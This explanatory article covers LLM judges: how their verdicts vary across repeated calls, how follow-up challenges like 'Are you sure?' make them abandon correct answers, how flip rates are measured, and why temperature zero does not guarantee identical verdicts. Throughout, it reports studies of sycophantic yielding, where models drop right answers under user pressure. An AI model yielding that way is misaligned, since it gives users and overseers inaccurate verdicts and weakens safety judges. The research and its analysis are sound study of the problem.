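# Sycophantic drift in LLM judges, and majority voting over repeated judgments at low temperature

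## What an LLM judge is and what it means to ask it again

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to give a verdict or score on a piece of text, usually one written by another model. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheap substitute for the people who compare chatbot answers, and found that GPT-4's preferences matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other.

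The same judge may give a different verdict, though, when asked about the same text again. Language models pick their words partly at random, so verdicts vary from run to run even when the prompt stays the same. When somebody argues with the judge, verdicts also tend to move toward what that person wants. A common remedy is to ask several times with the randomness turned down and keep the majority verdict. Voting averages out the variation between calls, but it doesn't correct an error that appears in every call, and can even entrench it.

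### What judges return, and who uses it

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives a template about as short as a judge prompt can be. Here it is with an invented article filled in:

> Is the sentence supported by the article? Answer "Yes" or "No".
>
> Article: The bridge opened to pedestrians in May 1932. It admitted cars the following spring.
>
> Sentence: Cars first crossed the bridge in 1933.

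Most judges would presumably answer "Yes". A strict reader could answer "No", since the article doesn't rule out a builder's lorry crossing earlier, and that ambiguity makes the example useful. Suppose a human checker has decided on "Yes", so that is the reference label.

An item is the thing being judged, here one sentence with its article. A binary verdict is a choice between two labels, such as yes/no, safe/unsafe or pass/fail. In a pairwise verdict, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks A or B, usually with the option of a tie. In their default prompt, Zheng and colleagues ask the judge for a short explanation before the letter. Other judges grade a single answer on a scale, often 1 to 5, sometimes 1 to 10.

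The format affects what counts as a change of verdict. A binary verdict either flips or doesn't, but a score can drop from 4 to 3 without much consequence. *Jagged Judges* (2026), Meta's stress test of nine models acting as judges, therefore counts a change on the five-point scale only when the score moves by at least two points. By contrast, Ayyagari's *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which uses pairwise verdicts, counts a move from A to a tie as a full change, like a reversal from A to B.

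LLM judges are best known for their use in benchmarks. In Arena-Hard, for instance, a judge compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model, and the win rate determines the ranking. Developers also use judges to decide whether a chatbot's reply to a dangerous request complies with a safety policy. In training, judges supply reward signals, so a model learns to produce whatever the judge prefers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) refers to hundreds of documented deployments in production systems.

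An unstable verdict does more damage in some uses than in others. A leaderboard averages over hundreds of items, so a few flipped verdicts may cancel out, but a safety filter acts on a single verdict.

### The distribution behind a single verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, which is called sampling. Temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token.

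The judge's "Yes" on the bridge item is one draw from a verdict distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which this judge, with this prompt and these settings, returns each possible verdict on this item. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No". The most probable verdict, "Yes", is the modal verdict. It is correct here, but a modal verdict can be wrong. If the probabilities were reversed, the modal verdict would be "No", and the judge would be wrong nine times in ten.

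Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, treat each output as a single draw from such a distribution. They asked judges to choose the best of five answers and sent each prompt 100 times, changing only the random seed. In a preliminary test with three judges at a low temperature of 0.25, the rate of agreement among the three ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 across the 100 rounds. Fixing the seed would have hidden this variation, since it returns the same single draw every time. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness".

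Sometimes a researcher can read the probabilities of the verdict tokens directly instead of repeating the question. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) did this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* and compared the most probable verdict with the probability-weighted average. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, so the less probable verdicts evidently carry information that a single answer omits.

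This shortcut can mislead when the judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. Wang and colleagues found that the distribution over verdicts is narrower after the judge has written out its reasoning, because the text already follows one line of argument, and another call might have produced a different one. For such a judge, the relevant distribution is over whole calls, including the explanation, and the practical way to estimate it is to call the judge repeatedly. Many commercial services no longer show token probabilities anyway, according to *Jagged Judges*.

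### Three ways of asking again

A *fresh repeat* sends the same prompt again in a new conversation. In a plain call, the model receives only that prompt, which doesn't include the earlier "Yes". The second verdict on the bridge item is therefore another draw with the same probabilities, 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No". A hundred fresh repeats would give roughly ninety "Yes" and ten "No", in no particular order.

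A *reworded repeat* also starts a new conversation without the earlier verdict, but it uses a different prompt with the same meaning, such as "Does the article back up the sentence? Reply Yes or No." The different input gives the judge a different verdict distribution. The probability of "Yes" might drop to 0.7, or it might drop to 0.4, which would change the modal verdict. No number of repeats with the first wording would reveal that change.

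Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two equivalent prompts on ten questions with two judges, running 20 trials for each combination of prompt, question and judge. The majority verdict changed with the wording in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since the majority in 20 trials can go either way when a judge is close to evenly split. Safety judges can also change their verdicts when researchers restate the policy in equivalent words. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that the items with changed verdicts are largely different for different judges. Its index of overlap between two judges' sets of flipped items, where 1 would mean identical sets, is well below 0.2 for every pair.

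A *follow-up challenge* continues the same conversation. After the judge answers "Yes", somebody replies, "Are you sure? I think the answer is No." The software sends the whole exchange back, so the model's input now contains the article, the question, its own "Yes" and the objection. The other two repeats include neither the earlier answer nor the objection, so only in a follow-up challenge can the new verdict depend on the old one or on what the other party wants to hear.

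The form of the conversation also affects a model's judgment. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, used multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. In one condition, they showed a model its own answer and the opposing answer side by side and asked which was more accurate. In the other, they presented the opposing answer as a user's rebuttal in the next turn. Models endorsed the same opposing answer more often when it came as a rebuttal.

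In a simple pipeline, nobody argues with an LLM judge about its grades. But some systems have several models debate until they agree, and a developer who dislikes a grade can type a reply disputing it.

*Jagged Judges* tests all of this on the same items. It first measures how often verdicts change without pressure from a speaker, using ten identical trials, then ten with a random 64-character string added to the system prompt, and a test that swaps the order of two arguments. It then tests single challenges and ten-turn conversations. Across the tests without pressure, the average share of changed verdicts was between 2% and 9% for each of the nine judges. Only changes beyond this baseline need pressure from a speaker to explain them.

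### Sycophancy and sycophantic drift

Kim and Khashabi describe sycophancy as a tendency to align responses with the user's beliefs. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses a narrower working definition, in which an assistant under pressure moves toward the answer or position the user pushes. Similarly, a judge shows *sycophantic drift* when its verdict moves, without good new evidence, toward the position the other party in the conversation is pushing.

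The condition about evidence is necessary, because a judge that never changed its verdict would be no better. If the objector produces a 1931 newspaper report of a car on the bridge, the judge ought to reconsider whether the sentence is true (though arguably not whether the article supports it). The objection "I think the answer is No" provides almost no evidence. Many arguments fall between these two cases because they sound good but are wrong, and it is hard to say how far a sensible judge should move in response. Atwell and colleagues (2025) propose calling a shift sycophantic only where it exceeds the shift a rational Bayesian reasoner would make on the same evidence. This is clean in principle, but applying it requires working out what the rational shift would be.

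Drift can also lead a judge to the right answer. *Jagged Judges* calls a change corrupting when it moves away from the reference label and corrective when it moves toward it. If the judge had started with "No" on the bridge item and switched to "Yes" because the user insisted, the change would be corrective even though the judge had caved.

Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and grouped them by the behavior they study, with some papers in several groups. The largest group, 44 papers, covers models that abandon a correct, checkable answer in favor of a user's error. Thirty papers cover open agreement with opinions and preferences, 12 cover praise of the user's abilities or character, and 11 cover validation of the user's emotions. Sycophancy benchmarks that test different behaviors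 can rank the same model differently. SycEval, which uses factual rebuttals, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which uses requests for personal advice, ranked Gemini the least. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. The experts disagreed about which behaviors count as sycophancy, especially softened feedback and a deferential tone. A judge that gives way on a verdict belongs in the checkable-answer group if a reference label exists, and in the opinion group if not.

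"Sycophantic drift" is even less settled, and is more a description than a technical term. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase for agreement that builds up over an agent's turns. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) describes much the same effect, in which a model moves from its first stance toward the user's view as a conversation goes on. The definition used here also includes a judge abandoning its verdict at the first challenge.

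Unlike sycophantic drift, random variation doesn't depend on which answer someone prefers. On fresh repeats, the bridge verdict is "No" about one time in ten. To distinguish drift from random variation, one can test the same item under pressure in both directions, with one speaker insisting on "Yes" and another on "No", and see whether the verdicts follow the speakers.

Another kind of drift involves no conversation. When a provider replaces its model, a pipeline can end up with a new judge even though its prompt and threshold stay the same. Engineers who monitor such systems also call this drift. *Who Drifted* (2026), for example, simulates it by swapping in a smaller model or by telling the same model to grade more strictly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay scores across five version updates and found a shift in severity every time. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5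 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6, so updates don't always push in the same direction. The change can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that after the update from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the scores were the same value, so the judge barely separated good work from bad. Sending the judge a fixed set of test items every day would reveal such changes, while fresh repeats on one version do not.

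### Two measures called "flip rate"

Papers that count changed verdicts often report a flip rate, but they don't all define it the same way. Yagubyan reports the fraction of an item's repeated verdicts that differ from the most frequent one. A clearer name for this is the *minority share*. Ayyagari reports the fraction of all pairs of runs in which the two verdicts differ, or *pairwise disagreement*.

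The bridge item shows how far apart they are. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the minority share is 0.10. Two runs disagree if the first gives "Yes" and the second "No", or the reverse, so the pairwise disagreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The judge is the same and so is the item, but one paper would report 10% and another 18%. (These are the long-run values. Ten actual runs that split nine to one contain 45 pairs, of which 9 disagree, and that makes 0.20.)

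With more than two verdicts, the disagreement is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If "Yes" keeps its 0.9 and "No" and "Unclear" split the rest equally, the minority share stays at 0.10 and the disagreement rises slightly to 0.185. A third verdict also raises the maximum minority share. Yagubyan reports a question with a flip rate of 56%, which would be impossible with two verdicts because the less frequent one can't exceed half.

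Averages don't convert this way. Take two items, one with a minority share of zero and one with 0.20. The mean is 0.10, as before, but the mean pairwise disagreement is 0.16, because the first item contributes zero and the second 0.32. Real judges are also uneven across items. On Yagubyan's 29 questions, one judge gave the same verdict every time on 8 and the other did so on 10, while each had 8 questions above 20%. Comparing Yagubyan's average of 13.6% with one of Ayyagari's would require the verdict counts for each item. Even then the comparison would be rough, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so the figure includes some preference for position.

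"Flip" has other meanings too. Norman and colleagues report a position flip rate, the fraction of items on which the verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) counts a "Turn of Flip" and a "Number of Flip". Both describe how a model's stance holds up under pressure from a user, not across repeated runs.

Pairwise disagreement is the more useful baseline for testing a judge with challenges, because a challenge experiment compares a first verdict with a second. On the bridge item, two fresh verdicts would differ 18% of the time without a challenge. If a challenge overturned 30% of first verdicts on similar items, attributing the whole 30% to sycophancy would be a mistake. Subtracting 18 points is only a rough correction, since a judge that can see its earlier answer may be more likely to repeat it than one that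 starts afresh.

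## How a follow-up challenge changes a judge's verdict

### One exchange, step by step

When a user disputes the "Yes" on the bridge item, the judge's next input contains that "Yes" and the objection, but not the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 from which the first verdict was sampled. The model computes new probabilities from the longer input and samples the second verdict from them.

Seeing its earlier "Yes" makes a judge more likely to answer "Yes" again, while an objection makes "No" more likely. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured the first effect in Gemma 3 12B. Gemma chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city, received advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy, and then gave a final answer. In some trials Gemma could see its first answer, and in others "xx" replaced it. Across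 all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice was left blank. A challenge often changes the verdict despite this tendency to repeat it.

A program can misread the second verdict. If a judge has said "No" and then answers "Are you sure?" with "Yes", it is standing by its "No", but a program that searches for the first yes or no will record a reversal. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) counted such replies as confirmations in *Are You Sure?*, but they could extract a verdict from only 82% of the replies to a challenge, compared with more than 95% of first answers. When the model rambled, they had to ask for a final answer in a third turn.

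### Why a judge gives way

The usual explanation is preference training. After learning to predict text, most chatbots are trained further on people's choices between pairs of answers, which makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) summarizes a 2023 Anthropic study which found that people and automated preference models sometimes favored a wrong but agreeable answer over a correct one, so training on such preferences teaches a model to agree.

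Training affects how readily a model yields to a challenge. When Laban and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on synthetic conversations, it lost 60% less accuracy when challenged. But they also found yielding in models that had not gone through preference training, so preference training can't be the only cause.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether the user's approval matters at the moment of answering. They gave four recent models factual questions along with a user's false belief. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The false belief moved the models by about the same amount in both cases. This is evidence against flattery aimed at a particular audience, but weaker evidence against preference training as the cause, because a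 habit learned in training could persist when the audience changes.

Another explanation is that models treat a challenge as a sign of error. People tend to ask "Are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake, so a correction is a natural continuation in human text. Consistent with this explanation, Shapira and colleagues found that models followed the same false claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. An apparently credible outside source influenced the models far more than the user did. However, an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so models seem to defer somewhat to the user as well.

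A third possibility is repetition, since an objection that names an answer puts that answer into the prompt again. In *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy*, a course project with one small model, Mistral 7B, andrejfsantos (2025) tried to separate this effect from deference. On multiple-choice science questions, a user's wrong opinion at the start of the prompt lowered accuracy from 75% to 41%. Mentioning the wrong answer in an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a shop called "Answer A", lowered it to 56%. Accuracy was 68% with the same irrelevant sentences without the answer's letter, so the mention itself lowered accuracy by about 12 points. An unfinished opinion that named no answer lowered it by about one point. If the effects simply add up, sycophancy accounts for roughly 22 of the 34 points lost when the user gave a wrong opinion.

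Repetition can't be the only cause, because simply asking "Are you sure?" also changes verdicts, even though the question doesn't mention an answer. The causes may well act together, with their relative influence varying between models.

### Kim and Khashabi's comparison

Kim and Khashabi wanted to know why models that do well as judges give in so easily when challenged in conversation. They drew 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets, covering common sense, logic, medicine and general academic knowledge, and had eight models answer them with written reasoning. They then paired conflicting answers from two models to the same question, using one as the original and the other as the challenge. The original answer was right in about half of the pairs, and whenever it was wrong, the challenge was correct.

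This design improves on a scripted objection because the challenges are sincere attempts at the question, with the kind of reasoning a user might offer. Kim and Khashabi also used greedy decoding (temperature zero), so sampling did not add to the changes.

In the main comparison, each rebuttal contained the challenger's full reasoning. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model chose the challenger's answer when it was presented as a rebuttal and when it was presented side by side with the original.

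| Model | All pairs: rebuttal | All pairs: side by side | Original right: rebuttal | Original right: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6 | 46.1 | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0 | 56.5 | 80.3 | 43.4 |
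| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1 | 40.6 | 49.6 | 25.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9 | 53.4 | 66.7 | 35.5 |

On average, the models sided with the challenger 56.1% of the time after a rebuttal and 43.6% of the time when the two positions were presented side by side. Seven of the eight models sided with the challenger more often after a rebuttal, and most of the differences are statistically significant, though DeepSeek-V3's is not. GPT-4o mini sided with the challenger less often after a rebuttal. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The three Llama models account for most of the average gap, which is only about four percentage points among the other five.

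Rebuttals were more effective when they included detailed reasoning, even if they were wrong. Kim and Khashabi compared rebuttals that gave the full reasoning, the reasoning with half its sentences removed, or only the final answer. Wrong rebuttals overturned correct original answers 45.2% of the time with the full reasoning, 34.3% with the shortened reasoning and 16.4% with only the final answer. The order was the same for every model except GPT-4.1, for which the final answer alone was slightly more effective than the shortened reasoning.

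Length alone doesn't explain this. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the quality of both arguments in 319 disputes on a 25-point scale. When the rebuttal succeeded, it scored 0.89 points higher than the original on average, and when it failed, the original scored 2.58 points higher, so the models responded to quality to some extent. But the scores overlapped a lot, and the scorer was itself a language model that might be swayed by the same arguments.

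The most effective challenge, "The answer should be C", contained no reasoning. It succeeded 84.5% of the time and overturned 75.7% of right answers. Kim and Khashabi conclude that casual feedback sways models more than formal critique does, but their averages support this only for that phrase. "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" succeeded 53.8% of the time, and a short remark about where the two arguments differed succeeded 48.6%, both below the full rebuttal's 56.1%.

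These figures are also evidence against repetition as the main cause. Two of the rebuttals named the answer only once, but a formally worded one that gave only the answer succeeded 24.1% of the time, while the blunt "The answer should be C" succeeded 84.5% of the time. The formal version asked the model to consider its prior analysis, which may have made it less likely to change its verdict.

### How to put an appeal to a judge

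Appeals against a judge's verdict can arise in practice. *Jagged Judges* gives the example of automated moderation, where a safety judge blocks a post and the affected person, or a model acting for them, submits a counterargument.

Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting the dispute side by side as an evaluation task in a new session, rather than adding the counterargument to the existing conversation. They score each method by subtracting the share of right answers overturned from the share of wrong answers corrected. The side-by-side format scores highest, at 24.6 points, against 21.1 for the full rebuttal and 17.1 for "The answer should be C". That last challenge corrects almost every wrong answer but also overturns most of the right ones.

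Starting a new session doesn't by itself stop a model from yielding to a challenge. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) placed rebuttals either inside the conversation or in a standalone prompt that anticipated the model's answer and called it wrong. On algebra problems, three commercial models yielded to the standalone version at a rate of 61.75%, against 56.52% for the in-conversation version. The rate of changes from right to wrong was more than twice as high with the standalone version, at 8.13% against 3.54%. On medical questions, the overall rates were about the same for both versions.

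A difference in prompts could explain why this result appears to contradict Kim and Khashabi. The standalone rebuttal presented only the challenger's case, while Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side prompt also contained the original answer and its reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is easier to sway when it isn't shown its first answer. The new prompt should therefore include the cases for and against the original verdict. It would also be sensible to leave out who wrote each case, and to run the comparison in both orders in case the judge favors the first or second position.

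An appeal can reduce accuracy even when the judge sees the competing answers side by side. In that setup, Kim and Khashabi's models abandoned about 31% of their right answers and 56% of their wrong ones. At those rates, appeals improve accuracy only if fewer than about 64% of the disputed verdicts were initially right. In the experiment, about half were. If every refusal by a good safety judge is appealed, the share could easily exceed 64%, and the appeals would then introduce more errors than they removed.

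### The experiments of 2023

In the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues, a model classifies something, a simulated user questions the answer without offering a new one, and the model confirms or changes its label. They ran 67,640 such conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five challenges. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

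Accuracy fell even though every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, because there were more right answers to lose. GPT-4 was initially right 88.4% of the time. It changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones, so it lost about nine percentage points and gained at most three or four. The gain could be smaller on questions with more than two options, where a model can change one wrong answer to another.

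How often answers changed depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. They changed 27.3% of the time after "Are you sure?" and 57.3% after "I don't think so, are you sure?" The rate was 47.0% when the user claimed a PhD in linguistics and 54.4% when the user said a teacher had called the answer wrong.

One of the tasks, SummEdits, resembles the bridge item because the model must decide whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. Models changed 48.8% of these verdicts. Of Gemini Pro's changes, 78.2% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", compared with 5.5% of GPT-4's. Challenging such a judge may therefore reveal a preference for one label as well as deference to the speaker.

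In *Ask Again, Then Fail*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and two other models on eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. They challenged only correct answers, by asking "Are you sure?", disagreeing openly, or suggesting a wrong answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, "Are you sure?" lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by about 44 points, a loss of two-thirds of its correct answers.

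Xie and colleagues also tested whether a lower temperature would make the models change fewer right answers when challenged. Temperature had an effect, but they found no clear pattern. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT lost 69.7% of its right answers at temperature zero, 67.0% at 0.5 and 69.8% at 1.0. Vicuna-13B's loss grew with temperature, from 31.0% near zero to 47.6% at 1.0. PaLM 2's loss was erratic, at 60.9% at zero, 6.1% at 0.4 and 27.6% at 1.0.

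A challenge changes the probabilities of the judge's possible verdicts, so there is no reason to expect temperature zero to prevent yielding. If "No" becomes the most probable verdict after the user objects, temperature zero selects "No" every time. A majority vote over repeated runs of the challenged conversation would have the same problem, since every run includes the objection.

### What newer models do under challenge

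Saadat and Nemzer repeated the basic experiment with newer models and 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each first answer, they tried "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" in separate conversations. Neither phrase suggests another answer. The table shows how many right answers each model gave up and how many wrong answers it corrected.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": lost / corrected | "You are wrong!": lost / corrected |
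|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 93 of its 131 right answers after "You are wrong!" and only nine after "Are you sure?", while GPT-5.2 lost more after "Are you sure?". Only the first result is what we would expect if models simply treated a challenge as a sign of error, since the flat contradiction should then have the greater effect. Some of this behavior probably reflects how each model learned to respond to particular phrases in training. Saadat and Nemzer did not include a neutral follow-up, so the smaller figures in the table could be ordinary variation, but 72 and 93 lost answers are hard to explain that way.

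*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* asks which conditions matter most. Eight models, with their extended reasoning switched off, answered 200 questions and then faced three rounds of pressure toward a chosen answer. Where the question had a correct answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. The share of conversations that ended with the model endorsing the pushed answer varied enormously with the type of question:

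| Type of question | Ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Well-established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles, one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles, several clues needed | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

In a statistical analysis of these results, the type of question explained far more of the variation than the choice of model did, and the style of pressure explained almost nothing. On questions with an answer, the main factor was how hard the user's claim was to check. Among the harder puzzles, the models yielded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't. In most cases where the models yielded, they lacked a good answer and relied on a confident user, and in only a few did they abandon an answer they could work out.

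When two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoned at the maximum setting, their rates of yielding on the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5%, respectively, to zero. On personal choices, the maximum setting made Sonnet 5 firmer but barely changed Luna.

How easily a follow-up challenge changes an LLM judge's verdict probably depends heavily on what it is judging. The bridge item is close to a simple lookup, so a judge should be able to hold its verdict. A choice between two decent essays has no answer to check and is presumably closer to the personal choices, although the experiment did not include any such verdicts.

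The finding about style comes from conversations that all contained the same core message, in which the user claimed to be "pretty sure" of the pushed answer. Only the introduction changed, with appeals to authority or emotion, for instance. Those additions produced slightly less agreement than plain repetition, which produced 15.0%. The result is little evidence about the effect of a milder or blunter core message, so it does not necessarily conflict with the large effects of wording in Kim and Khashabi's experiment. Timing mattered more than style, since 84.0% of the final concessions first appeared right after the first push.

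### When changing the verdict is rational

A judge that changes its verdict after an objection may be justified. Shapira and colleagues argue that yielding to a user is part of a generally useful ability to revise answers in response to new information, and that it becomes a problem when a model gives the user's word more weight than it deserves. On their account, whether a change is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new verdict turns out to be correct.

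An objection carries evidence if it is more likely to occur when the verdict is wrong than when it is right. Suppose the judge's "Yes" on the bridge item has a 0.9 probability of being right, and a second reader, who gets such questions right 70% of the time, says "No". If "Yes" is right, the reader has made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.3. If "No" is right, the reader says so with a probability of 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the probability that "Yes" is right becomes

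0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

The judge should be less confident but still answer "Yes". It should switch to "No" only if the reader is right more than 90% of the time.

Suppose the objection comes from somebody who wants the sentence removed and would dispute any "Yes". The objection is then equally likely whether the verdict is right or wrong, so the probability stays at 0.9. The same is true when a user appeals every blocked post. The appeal may still contain an argument or a fact that the judge can check, and that can count as evidence whatever the user's motive.

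Rational updating could also change some verdicts at higher temperatures. If a judge's verdict probabilities matched its confidence and the software sampled in proportion to them, the drop in confidence from 0.90 to 0.79 would raise the share of "No" verdicts from 10% to 21%. At temperature zero, the verdict would remain "Yes".

Actual models depart from this standard. Kumaran and colleagues compared models with an ideal observer that uses the same formula, and found that the models gave opposing advice too much weight relative to supporting advice. *BASIL* (2025), which also measures distance from the Bayesian answer, found that social pressure increased the error in models that already moved too far on the evidence. In models that moved too little, it usually reduced the error, because the effect of the pressure happened to offset their underreaction to the evidence.

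### What a fair test needs

Xie and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so any change made the answer wrong, and a model that never changed its answers would have scored perfectly. A test must also challenge wrong first verdicts to distinguish a judge that corrects its mistakes from one that never changes its verdict.

In a test by Shapira and colleagues where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Opus looked much better by this measure, but it also adopted the suggestion only 27% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Prompts intended to reduce sycophancy also made models less responsive to trustworthy sources. Removing a small set of internal weights that supported sycophancy had the same effect in open models.

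Chance can still make a comparison of right and wrong first verdicts misleading. Suppose we ask the judge about the bridge again without showing its first answer. The new verdict is "No" 10% of the time after a first "Yes", and "Yes" 90% of the time after a first "No". Since "Yes" is correct, the judge appears to correct its errors and keep its right answers, although nobody has given it a reason to do either.

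The remedy is a control conversation with a neutral follow-up of similar length, such as "Please state your final verdict in the same format." It should leave the first verdict visible, as the real challenge does. Fresh repeats are a worse baseline because they omit the first verdict and add no text. Extra text alone can lower accuracy. In the Mistral experiment, adding irrelevant sentences that named no answer lowered it from 75% to 68%.

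### Judges in debates between models

In some systems, several models debate a question and a judge picks one of their answers. A judge that merely echoes the debaters could ruin the result. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving the judge one of eight sets of instructions, which ranged from insisting on independent reasoning to asking for maximum agreement. The judges were Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the questions came from two standard multiple-choice benchmarks.

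The instructions barely affected accuracy. It stayed around 86% to 87% on the common-sense questions in the settings Yao and colleagues describe, and was also stable on the harder academic questions. They conclude that a moderate or fixed setting is good enough for the judge.

This result has several limitations. The judge had to choose one of the debaters' answers, so its instructions could not change the verdict when the debaters agreed. It also read the competing answers together, much as in Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side condition, and no user disputed a verdict it had already given. Finally, telling a model to be agreeable may not change how agreeable it is.

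Yao and colleagues' measurements suggest that the judge's behavior does matter. Across debates on the common-sense questions, judges with higher sycophancy scores more often reached a wrong result after a disagreement in which at least one debater had started with the right answer (correlation 0.639). However, another language model, GPT-5-mini, assigned those scores from the judge's record, and it may have rated bad decisions as less independent simply because they were bad.

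## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same verdict

A judge may change its verdict when given the same input in a new call, even if nobody has disputed the first verdict. This can happen because the software samples tokens at random or because the hardware computes the model's scores slightly differently from one call to the next. Temperature zero removes the random sampling but not the differences in computation, which can change the verdict when the scores for two verdicts are nearly equal.

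### What the temperature setting does

Before a model writes a token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token it could write. The software converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Dividing by a small T enlarges the differences between scores, so a lower temperature gives the leading token a larger share. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1 and the others approach 0. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding).

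Suppose a judge comparing two answers is about to write its verdict. Token A has a score of 2.00, token B has 1.98, and every other token scores far lower. At temperature T, A's probability then depends only on the gap of 0.02 and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−0.02 / T)). If a numerical error shifts the gap by 0.03 on the next call, B leads by 0.01.

| Temperature | Probability of A, no error | Probability of A, with the error |
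|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.498 |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.475 |
| 0.01 | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the judge's logit for A is less than 0.03 above its logit for B, and an error shifts the gap by 0.03 in B's favor. At temperature zero, this error reverses the verdict every time it occurs. At temperature 1, it changes fewer than one verdict in a hundred, too few to notice among the ordinary sampling variation. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) is therefore the setting most sensitive to small errors on close calls, although it is the steadiest on everything else. If A led by 2 logits, the same error would make no difference at temperature zero, while sampling at temperature 1 would still pick B about 12% of the time.

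For the bridge item from earlier, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1 correspond to a wide logit gap of about 2.2 between "Yes" and "No", so a judge that wrote only its verdict would answer "Yes" on every call at temperature zero. A judge that writes an explanation first has many more chances to produce different output from one call to the next.

### Where the errors come from

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 plus 2 is 258. The errors in real systems are usually much smaller, but generating a single token takes billions of operations.

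A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time, so rounding alone can't explain why the same prompt gives different results. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarizes a 2025 explanation by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab. A server usually processes a prompt in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch can affect how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums. The computation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the user doesn't control the batch. A judge's verdict on a close call could therefore depend on how busy the service is.

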